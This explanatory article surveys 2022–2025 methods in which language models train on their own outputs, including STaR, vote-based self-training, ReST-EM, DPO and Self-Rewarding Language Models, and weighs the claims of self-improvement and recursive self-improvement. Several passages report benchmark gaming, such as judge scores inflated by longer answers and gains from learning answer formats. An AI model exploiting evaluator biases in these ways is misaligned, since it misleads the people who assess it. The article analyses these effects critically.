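# Language models trained on their own outputs, and the claims that they were improving themselves, 2022 to 2025

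## What does it mean for a language model to train on its own output?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Self-training means updating the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, on text the model wrote, usually after a filter has removed some of it. In methods published between 2022 and 2025, models trained on their own worked solutions, their own judgments about which of two answers was better, practice questions they had made up, and rewards computed only from their own confidence. Scores on reasoning tests often rose, and many readers took the results as AI improving itself.

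*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes the two concerns that drove this work. Training data written by experts is expensive and scarce, and once a model nearly matches its human teachers, it may no longer learn much from their feedback. A model that could produce its own training data and feedback would avoid both problems.

### Pretraining, sampling and reward

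A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a vast amount of mostly human text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes an answer, something outside or inside the model assigns that answer a number called the reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward comes from checking something definite, such as the final number in a mathematics problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this method central to recent gains in reasoning.

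The base model here is the model before a given round of self-training, even if it has already been fine-tuned. Many papers use the term only for a model fresh from pretraining. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) reports that models tend to do better at arithmetic when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. These written steps are called the rationale.

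Because the model draws its words at random, one prompt can yield many different answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. If a model gets a question right three times in eight, its pass@1 on that question is 0.375 and its pass@8 is 1 − (5/8)⁸, or about 0.98. A benchmark score averages pass@1 or pass@k over all the questions in the benchmark.

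### One question through one round

Most self-improvement methods for language models follow the pattern that *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out in three steps: generate several answers, verify them, and update the model on the result. In an invented example, a model is asked how much a family pays for seven tickets if tickets cost £12 and every third ticket is half price. The third and sixth tickets cost £6 each, so the family pays £72.

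In the generation step, the model writes eight solutions. Three give 72, four apply the discount only once and give 78, and one omits the discount and gives 84. If all eight solutions had been the same, there would have been nothing to choose between and the round would have ended here.

*Select.* An answer key, a list of correct answers from outside the model, gives 72. A short script compares each solution's final number with the key and keeps the three solutions that match, along with their rationales. Nobody reads the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out would also be kept.

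*Update.* The plainest method is to fine-tune the model on the three survivors, which raises the probability of writing text like them. Carried to its limit on this one question, that would take the chance of answering 72 from 3/8 to 1. Reinforcement learning is usually gentler. It gives a reward of 1 for 72 and 0 for anything else, and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the old model. In the ideal solution each answer's new probability is proportional to

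old probability × exp(reward / β).

With β = 1, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.375 to about 0.62, and with β = 0.5 it rises to about 0.82. Song and colleagues treat both methods as one operation, which multiplies the old probabilities by a weight that depends on the verifier's score and then fits a new model to the result.

In practice, the update uses thousands of questions at once, and they all change the same weights. The model's improvement on the ticket question is of little interest because training used the answer key for that question. A better score on questions left out of training would be more interesting. In the next round, the updated model writes new solutions.

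Any direction in a round of training comes from the selecting step. Without that step, the model does not change on average. Training on all eight solutions, under the same prompt that produced them, pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to how often it already gives that answer, and these pushes cancel. In symbols, the expectation of ∇ log f(y|x) is zero when the answers y come from the model f itself. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, note a similar result for classifiers. If the current classifier labels every example and a new one is trained on all of them, the new classifier performs just as the old one did.

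### Where the selecting signal comes from

The loops therefore differ most in what does the selecting. There are five main sources, and on the ticket question they do not agree.

| Source of the signal | How it selects | What it keeps of the eight solutions | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares the final answer with a known correct one | The three that reach 72 | Yes |
| Vote among the model's own samples | Treats the most frequent final answer as correct | The four that reach 78 | No |
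| The model's own judgment | Uses the model's grades, or its confidence, as the score | Whichever it prefers, right or wrong | No |
| A program | Runs the output or checks it against formal rules | Those with sound calculations | Yes |
| Another model | Uses a separate model's scores | Whichever that model prefers | Yes |

An outside check is a verifier whose verdict does not come from the model being trained. The verifier does not have to be good, so a second model that makes many mistakes still counts as an outside check.

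STaR, a 2022 method, trained a model on its own rationales and used answer keys written by people to select the successful ones. The reinforcement learning behind well-known commercial and open models also used such keys. These models, which He and colleagues say include DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, wrote their own answers and trained on the ones that passed. By the bare definition, then, a good deal of ordinary model training is self-training, and "the model learned from its own outputs" is a much weaker statement than it sounds.

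Majority voting and the model's own judgment are attractive because they need no answer key. He and colleagues class rewards from agreement or confidence as intrinsic, because the model alone generates them. Majority-vote training assumes that answers on which samples agree tend to be correct. That assumption fails on the ticket question, where the update would reinforce the misreading. The model's judgment can be obtained in several ways. The model can be prompted to score an answer, as in the 2024 work on Self-Rewarding Language Models. Song and colleagues prompted for a score from 1 to 10, and also used a version based on the probability the model gives to the word "Correct". A method can also use as the reward the probability the model gave to its own words while writing them, without prompting it for a judgment.

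Running a program is a stricter check, but only of what the program tests. If the model writes its ticket solution as code, the computer will evaluate 7 × 12 − 6 and return 78, which rules out arithmetic mistakes but doesn't correct the model's misreading of the problem. A test suite that spells out the wanted behaviour is a much stronger check, and a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, is stronger again. If the model wrote the tests itself, however, the check still depends on the model's own judgment.

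The last category, in which a second model supplies the signal, is the least well defined. The second model may be a reward model trained on human ratings, in which case people supply the signal indirectly. It may also be a stronger model that grades the answers. If the stronger model also writes them, the method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, and gains should be expected. A frozen earlier copy of the same model is harder to classify, but it probably belongs with the model's own judgment, since the two are likely to share most of their blind spots.

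Who writes the questions doesn't determine how the answers are marked. A model can invent its own problems and have a program mark the answers, or it can settle the answers by vote. R-Zero, a 2025 system that invents its own problems, uses a vote, so He and colleagues classify it under majority voting.

### Self-training before language models

The idea of training a machine on its own output is about sixty years old. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges on the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher's answers with the machine's own decisions. According to this analysis, the machine no longer converges on the best possible detector, but it performs almost as well in any practical case.

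Thirty years later, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* applied the same method to text. One task was to distinguish living plants from factories in 7,538 occurrences of the word "plant". Yarowsky first used the clue words "life" and "manufacturing" to label 82 occurrences as living plants and 106 as factories. A classifier trained on those found further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment" nearby, and labelled the cases where it was now confident. It then trained again on the larger set, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. Accuracy across the tested words passed 96%, and by the end the two original clue words no longer ranked highest as evidence.

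Labels that a model produces for its own training came to be called pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a neural network on unlabelled images by treating the class it rated most probable for each image as the true one. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labelled examples, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. Lee also argued that the method amounts to penalising the network for being unsure, and He and colleagues trace today's confidence rewards back to this line of work. The characteristic problem with those rewards seems to go back to it too. Amini and colleagues describe a snowball effect, in which wrong pseudo-labels train the next classifier, which then produces more of them.

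These systems could learn without someone labelling every example because unlabelled data from the world carries information of its own. Yarowsky's program produced its own labels, but the sentences came from real text, and the method relied on the fact that an English word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document. A language model that writes its own rationales, and sometimes its own questions, has less of this outside information to learn from.

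### Five things that people call self-improvement

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complain that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement broadly, as a loop that runs repeatedly without continuing human supervision but may use teacher models and outside verifiers. By that definition, a model trained every night to copy a stronger teacher is improving itself. It helps to separate five claims and ask what evidence each would need.

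**Retrying** means that the model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes another, or samples forty answers and reports the most common, without any change to its weights. Huang and Chang say that prompting of this sort does not improve the model's reasoning ability, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classes revision within a single episode as only local improvement. The evidence that retrying works would be a final answer better than the first draft, though producing it takes more computing. In a new session without retries, the score returns to its old level.

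One round of self-training changes the model's weights, so any gain should persist in a new session. Researchers can test this by giving the base model and the updated model the same unseen questions, with the same prompt and the same number of samples. Even a clear difference needs careful interpretation, because, as Song and colleagues point out, a benchmark may require answers in a particular format, and a model can gain points by learning the format without improving its underlying answers.

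If a model's score rises after three rounds of training on its own output, the cause may be the tripled data and training rather than the repetition. A fair comparison would let the base model generate the same total number of answers, select from them in the same way, and train once for as long. If the repeated version still scores higher, the improved model from round one produced better training data for round two. How long this can continue depends largely on the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much the verifier's selection improves on the model's average answer.

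**Changing the learning method.** In the methods described so far, people fixed the number of samples, the filter and the update rule. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent improved by a fixed updater from one whose updater is itself revised. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, describes a procedure P that chooses what experience to collect, how to evaluate it, which data to train on and how to apply the update. To test whether a system has improved this procedure, one could train one copy of a learner L with P and another with the system's revised procedure P′, hold data and computing equal, and compare the copies on a test that neither procedure could affect. The copy trained with P′ would have to learn better, since a higher score for the system that wrote P′ is not evidence that the procedure improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement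 in Physical AI* (2026) likewise judges a revised improver by the learning that follows from it.

**Recursive self-improvement.** In 1965, the same year as Scudder's paper, the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

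The argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and it does not explain how a weaker system might reach that point. Even if a machine designs better than people do, each further design may be harder to find than the last. An experiment would therefore have to show more than one successful revision of the learning method. The revised method must find a further revision, that one must find another, and the gains for a given effort must not dwindle. Recent writers often use a weaker standard and call any revision of the improver recursive. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an older scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, on which weak recursive self-improvement optimises within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong kind improves the ability to improve. According to the paper, no deployed system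 had convincingly reached the strong kind as of July 2026.

A model can also help build its successors without training on its own answers. According to an Anthropic essay cited by Chen and colleagues, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while the choice of research problems remained the bottleneck. This is closer to the machine design that Good had in mind than anything in the ticket example.

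## How can a model learn from its own reasoning?

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a loop much like the one in the ticket example on GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion weights. Many datasets pair questions with correct answers, but few include the reasoning in between, because it is expensive to have people write it. STaR uses the answers to get the reasoning from the model itself. The researchers believed it was the first technique that let a pretrained language model repeatedly improve itself.

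Later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher than the models from this period. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, 2025) describes these later models as products of large-scale reinforcement learning. The differences between the older scores are still useful because they show which parts of each loop improved performance.

### STaR, step by step

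1. People write about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer. These examples go at the front of every prompt, so that the model imitates their format.
2. The model makes one attempt at each training question. It takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing at random.
3. A script compares the final answers with the answer key and keeps the attempts that match.
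4. For each failed question, the script puts the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. If the new rationale ends at the right answer, the script keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. Fine-tuning on everything kept produces a new model, which goes back to step 2. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original GPT-J, to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones).

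STaR retries failed questions with hints because the model would otherwise learn nothing from them. The method multiplies each answer's effect on the weights by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong. Without hints, the model would therefore stop improving once it stopped solving new training questions.

The first test was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the carrying written out. GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. One round with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. Without hints, the model did poorly on sums of each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

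On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples and no training. STaR raised the score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. The score rose by far fewer points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations each. It went from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds without hints, then to 10.7% after another ten rounds with hints.

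### The model thirty times larger

The best-known claim about STaR is that it made GPT-J perform about as well as GPT-3, a model 30 times its size. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5% and GPT-3 scored 73.0%. But other researchers had fine-tuned this GPT-3 to answer directly, while STaR trained GPT-J to write out its reasoning first. The comparison therefore doesn't show how GPT-3 would have scored with the same training.

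Comparing GPT-J with itself is more informative. It scored 60.0% when fine-tuned on all the correct answers without rationales, so the rationales added 12.5 points with the same answer key. That figure probably overstates the gain a little, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until the score levelled off and reported the best result on a development set of 1,221 questions.

This method depends on an answer key from outside the model. The 9,741 CommonsenseQA training questions came with correct answers, and training used only the GPT-J rationales that reached those answers. In the hinted retries, the prompt from which GPT-J wrote its own training data also included the correct answer.

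### Where STaR stopped, and what slipped through

By the end, GPT-J had produced rationales to train on for 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions, 78.2% without hints and 8.5% with them. On GSM8K the figure was only 28.7%, of which hints accounted for half a percentage point. More than two thirds of the word problems were too hard for GPT-J to turn into training data. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

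The answer key contains only the final answer, so a model can be marked correct even when its reasoning is bad. With five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. One question asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was a tree. Hints could make this problem worse. In one case the model argued that a man would wait for his wife at the airport, because people wait for flights there, but then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

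Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, but this produced more correct answers reached by luck, with bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

Some evidence suggests that the rationales still improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the earlier one. They also preferred STaR's explanations to human ones, but the human explanations were poor. For example, one explanation of why fungus grows in caves was "Rivers flow trough valleys."

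### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Zelikman and colleagues suggested that STaR could run on questions without an answer key by using the most frequent answer among many samples instead. This voting method came from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which used it only to answer questions, not to train the model. Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

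Seven months after STaR, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used the vote to select training data. For each training question, they sampled 32 solutions from PaLM and kept only those that reached the most frequent answer. They then turned each one into four training examples, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with and without the rationale in the response, so that the model would not adapt to a single style. Each question therefore yielded up to 128 examples.

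An invented question illustrates the uses and limits of the vote. A pump adds 5 litres a minute to a 60-litre tank that is already one third full. How many minutes will it take to fill the tank? The tank needs another 40 litres, so the answer is 8.

Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions arrive at 8. Another 7 leave out the water already in the tank and arrive at 12, 5 arrive at 4, and the remaining 6 all have different answers. The vote selects 8, although most of the solutions are wrong, and 56 correct examples go into training. "Majority" in this literature usually means the most frequent answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, even a model that is right only 30% of the time can win the vote, provided its correct answers agree and its wrong answers differ from one another.

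Now suppose the model tends to overlook the words "one third full". This time 17 solutions say 12, 11 say 8, and 4 say something else. The vote picks 12, so the model is trained on 68 examples of the same mistake. An answer key would have kept only the 11 correct solutions, which the vote discards. Dropping questions on which the samples disagree would not help either. The wrong answer has 53% of the votes here, while the right answer had only 44% in the first case, so a cut-off at half would keep this question and drop the first one.

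Whether the method works therefore depends on how often the most common answer is correct. On the GSM8K training questions, Huang and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more likely to be correct. When the most common answer was wrong, fewer solutions tended to reach it, so it made up less of the training data. For PaLM on these questions, at least, the most common answer was usually correct.

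### What PaLM gained from one round

The table shows PaLM's percentage accuracy before and after this training, for a single answer with a rationale and for a vote over many answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Single, before | Vote, before | Single, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP | Reading with calculation | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
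| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice questions | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice questions | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | The same, from another subset | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

The headline figures, such as the rise from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, compare votes over many sampled answers before and after training. The trained model's single answers are more revealing. They were right 73.5% of the time on the same benchmark, slightly less often than the old model's vote. Much of the gain seems to come from the model learning to do in one attempt what had previously taken a vote over dozens.

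But that can't be the whole explanation. On OpenBookQA and both ANLI sets, a single answer from the new model beat the old model's vote, and taking a vote among the new model's answers raised the score on all six benchmarks. The new votes did use a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, because that worked best after training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's output having become less varied.

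Much of the improvement came from training on the rationales. Training on the winning answers alone raised the single-answer score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 61.6%, while the full method raised it to 73.5%.

They also trained one model on questions from all six benchmarks and tested it on six others. Every score rose. The gains were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points on the three tests that differed substantially from anything in training. The largest gains, 8 to 10 points, came on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task that the training questions already covered.

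UL2, a much weaker public model, gained little from the same training. Its single-answer score rose from 5.4% to 6.1% on GSM8K and fell from 35.9% to 35.4% on ANLI-A2. "Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" suggests that larger models have more to draw on. Voting also picks the right answer only when the model gives it more often than any single wrong one, which is unlikely at 5% accuracy.

Solutions from the large PaLM model helped smaller versions of PaLM far more than UL2's own solutions helped UL2. Training on the large PaLM's solutions raised the 8-billion-weight version's score on GSM8K from 5.0% to 33.4%, and the 62-billion-weight version's from 29.7% to 57.4%, just above the large model's score before self-training. This is distillation rather than self-training, because the smaller models learned from a larger model's solutions.

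The method needs questions but no answer key. To test whether PaLM could also supply the questions, Huang and colleagues gave it ten real GSM8K questions and had it write more like them. They then trained it on the new questions for which its answers largely agreed. Its single-answer score reached 66.2% and its vote score 78.1%, compared with 73.5% and 82.1% after training on the real questions. Self-written questions were clearly better than no training, but produced a single-answer score 7 points lower than questions written by people.

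The paper describes only one pass of generating, voting and training, and Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, also class it as a single iteration. The title's claim that models "can self-improve" therefore rests on one round. That round is evidence that a model can gain from training without an answer key, but it doesn't show whether a second round would have helped. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *Quiet-STaR* that STaR still works when a vote replaces the answer key, but performs less well in the end.

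### Several rounds with the answer key back

Singh and colleagues studied repetition more directly. Their method, ReST-EM, simplifies an earlier one called ReST (Reinforced Self-Training). ReST allows graded scores, raises the passing mark in successive training steps, mixes in answers written by people, and keeps training the model from the previous round. ReST-EM marks each solution right or wrong, trains only on the model's own solutions, and restarts from the base model each round, as STaR does.

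Unlike STaR, ReST-EM samples many random solutions and gives the model no hints. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that hints produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the same problem with random sampling. The two groups used very different models, which may explain their opposite conclusions.

On the programming benchmark used for training, restarting from the base model gave scores similar to those from training without restarting, but it did substantially better on a separate coding test. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists recent variants of STaR that restart and others that don't.

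The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a 1977 algorithm for fitting a model when part of what it has to explain is hidden. For a question x, the aim is to raise

log Σ p(y|x) r(x,y),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions y, p(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y, and r(x,y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The sum is simply the model's chance of being right. There are far too many possible solutions to add up, so the algorithm works with a quantity that can never exceed this one:

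E_q[log r(x,y)] − KL(q‖p).

q is a second distribution over solutions, E_q is an average over q, and KL measures how far q is from the model's own distribution p. The expectation step holds the model fixed and finds the best q, which is proportional to r(x,y) × p(y|x). This q is the model's distribution with the wrong solutions removed, and it can be approximated by sampling solutions and filtering them. The maximisation step holds q fixed and moves the model towards it, which amounts to fine-tuning on the solutions that pass the filter. In the ticket example, q gives a third of the probability to each of the three correct solutions.

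If both steps of the loop are exact, neither can lower the second quantity. This guarantee covers only the training questions, so it does not imply a better score on new ones. It may also fail in practice, because real fine-tuning is inexact.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, on the model's own solutions to 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers checked the mathematics against an answer key and the code with test cases, then trained on at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.

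On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, about 6 points above the base model. Most of the gain came in the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered scores on both APPS and the separate coding test, while accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round. Each round produces new solutions to the same problems, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as MATH.

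They also tested whether the gains came from repeating the process or from having more data. The base model wrote three times as many solutions to the MATH problems, and a single round of training on them gave 40.3%, compared with 41.9% from three rounds. Repetition therefore seems to have helped, though the evidence is thin. The gap is 1.6 points, and in another experiment 4,000 training questions gave a slightly lower score than 2,000. They took this as a possible sign of random variation between runs, but repeating the runs to check would have cost too much.

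The evidence about the quality of the training data is firmer. *Beyond Human Data* compared two ways of training a model on about 5,000 MATH questions, using either one human-written solution per question or one correct solution that the model had written itself. The model did better when trained on its own solutions. The paper suggests that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written. But a smaller PaLM 2 model gained more from the large model's solutions than from its own.

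### What V-STaR and Quiet-STaR changed

STaR and ReST-EM discard wrong solutions. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) paired them with correct ones to train a separate verifier model that ranks candidate solutions when the system answers a new question. After three rounds with Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, accuracy on mathematics and code was 4 to 17 points higher than with earlier methods. Part of that advantage comes from extra attempts, since V-STaR was scored on the best-ranked of 64 solutions and STaR on a single one. On GSM8K, though, the verifier also beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions.

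Three rounds of V-STaR also outperformed one round with the same total number of solutions, which supports the ReST-EM result on repetition. A fourth round on a coding benchmark added only 0.3 points. The method still relied on answer keys and test cases to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Quiet-STaR does not need the question-and-answer datasets. The model reads ordinary web pages and writes a short hidden rationale after every token. The reward depends on how much the rationale improves the model's prediction of the text that follows, compared with the average for other rationales at the same point. That text serves as the answer key, and it too comes from outside the model.

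Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-weight model, on web pages rich in mathematics. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, although it had trained on neither. Longer hidden rationales gave larger gains. With more training, several scores eventually fell, perhaps because nothing in the training tied the rationales to those tests.

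The method is also slow, because the model writes many hidden tokens for each visible one. To speed it up, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages, from easier to harder forms of reasoning. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction, without the hidden rationales.

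## Can a model be its own judge?

The loops in the previous section trained on questions with one correct final answer, so a script could check solutions against a key or count votes. Neither method works for most chatbot requests, such as one for a wedding speech, because they have no single correct answer. In January 2024 a group at Meta and New York University had a model write several answers to each request, grade them itself, and train on the grades.

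### Training on pairs of answers

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so developers commonly trained chatbots on such pairs. They trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

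The derivation starts from the formula for reinforcement learning in the first section, where each answer's ideal new probability is proportional to its old probability × exp(reward / β). DPO runs this formula backwards. If the new model is the ideal result of training on some reward, that reward must equal β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. When two answers to one prompt compete, the constant cancels. A standard model of choice, named after Bradley and Terry, then converts the difference in reward into the chance that a judge picks the first answer. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training loss is

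−log σ( β log[new(w) / old(w)] − β log[new(l) / old(l)] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, "old" is a frozen copy of the model, and "new" is the copy in training.

At the start the two copies are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1, σ rises only to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Getting σ to 0.9 would take a relative shift of about 3.5 billion to one. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each answer has 300 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's probability by about 4% in the preferred answer and lower it by about 4% in the rejected one.

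Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's writing could degenerate without this weighting. The loss works the same way whether the preferences come from humans, another model, or the model itself.

### The self-rewarding loop

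In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model to judge its own answers. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on small sets of good answers and good judgments, and called the result M1.

From there, each round begins with new prompts. The current model writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer out of 5 three times, and a script averages the grades. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless they tie. If four answers about keeping a basil plant alive average 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0, training pushes the model towards the first and away from the last, and doesn't use the two in between. DPO on 3,964 of M1's pairs produced M2, and DPO on 6,942 of M2's pairs produced M3.

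Under the grading prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, one for each of five criteria, none of which is specifically factual accuracy. The first point is for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the request, and the third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for an expert answer tailored to the user with nothing superfluous.

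The wording of this prompt made a large difference. A model fine-tuned only on good answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with an earlier prompt that described the five grades as multiple-choice options. The rejected answers also mattered. When the researchers trained without them, fine-tuning on 11,254 answers with perfect scores much as STaR trains on correct solutions, the model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

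| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K word problems (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

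AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 requests. For each one, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate measures how strongly it favours the tested model. M3's win rate of 20.44% was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). The paper's abstract highlights this comparison. On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M3 to M2 in 47.7% of comparisons and M2 to M3 in 12.5%, and the rest were ties.

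Three of the researchers also judged each pair of answers themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and the later models had a progressively larger advantage over the baseline. These results agree with GPT-4's verdicts, but the comparison covered only 50 prompts.

### Longer answers, higher scores

M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's. Yuan and colleagues noted that this "may be a factor in relative performance", and later work on AlpacaEval suggests that length was a large factor.

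Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how far length alone could move the score. They told various models to answer "with as much detail as possible", without changing their weights. This prompt raised the June 2023 GPT-4 from 15.8% to 23.2%, above M3's score. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 50% to 64.3% against its own ordinary answers, and fell to 22.9% when told to be concise.

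Their correction uses a regression to predict GPT-4's preference on each request from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the request is for the baseline, and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its score only from 50% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

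The correction helped the models that M3 had outscored. Claude 2, whose answers averaged 1,069 characters, rose from 17.2% to 28.2%. The June 2023 GPT-4, at 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Two open models with answers about as long as M3's, at 2,521 and 2,616 characters, lost 3.5 and 4.9 points. If M3's score fell by a similar amount, it would be more than ten points below Claude 2's. M3's higher original score is therefore weak evidence that it was better than the models it had outscored.

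The small human evaluation can't rule out the same bias, because people also tend to prefer longer answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), also from Meta and New York University, describes the bias in both human and model judges, and warns that longer answers are more likely to contain mistakes that evaluators miss. The bias can also arise when a model is trained on another model's judgments. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs chosen by a simple rule, probably because GPT-4o favoured length.

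On AlpacaEval, M3 improved in most categories of request but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded from this that their training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better. M3 also scored lower than M1 on seven of nine standard benchmarks, including GSM8K and Natural Questions, a test of factual recall on which the score fell from 35.48% to 31.86%. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that five of the nine benchmarks score the model by the probability it assigns to each option, which is very different from what the loop trains. This doesn't explain the drops on GSM8K and Natural Questions, though M3 still beat the original Llama 2 on both.

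### What came from outside the loop

The loop itself needed no human grades, but several other things shaped the result.

| What the researchers used | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| 3,200 requests with good answers | People wrote them for the Open Assistant dataset, and the researchers took only top-ranked answers |
| 1,630 examples of judging | A fine-tuned Llama 2 wrote them, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings |
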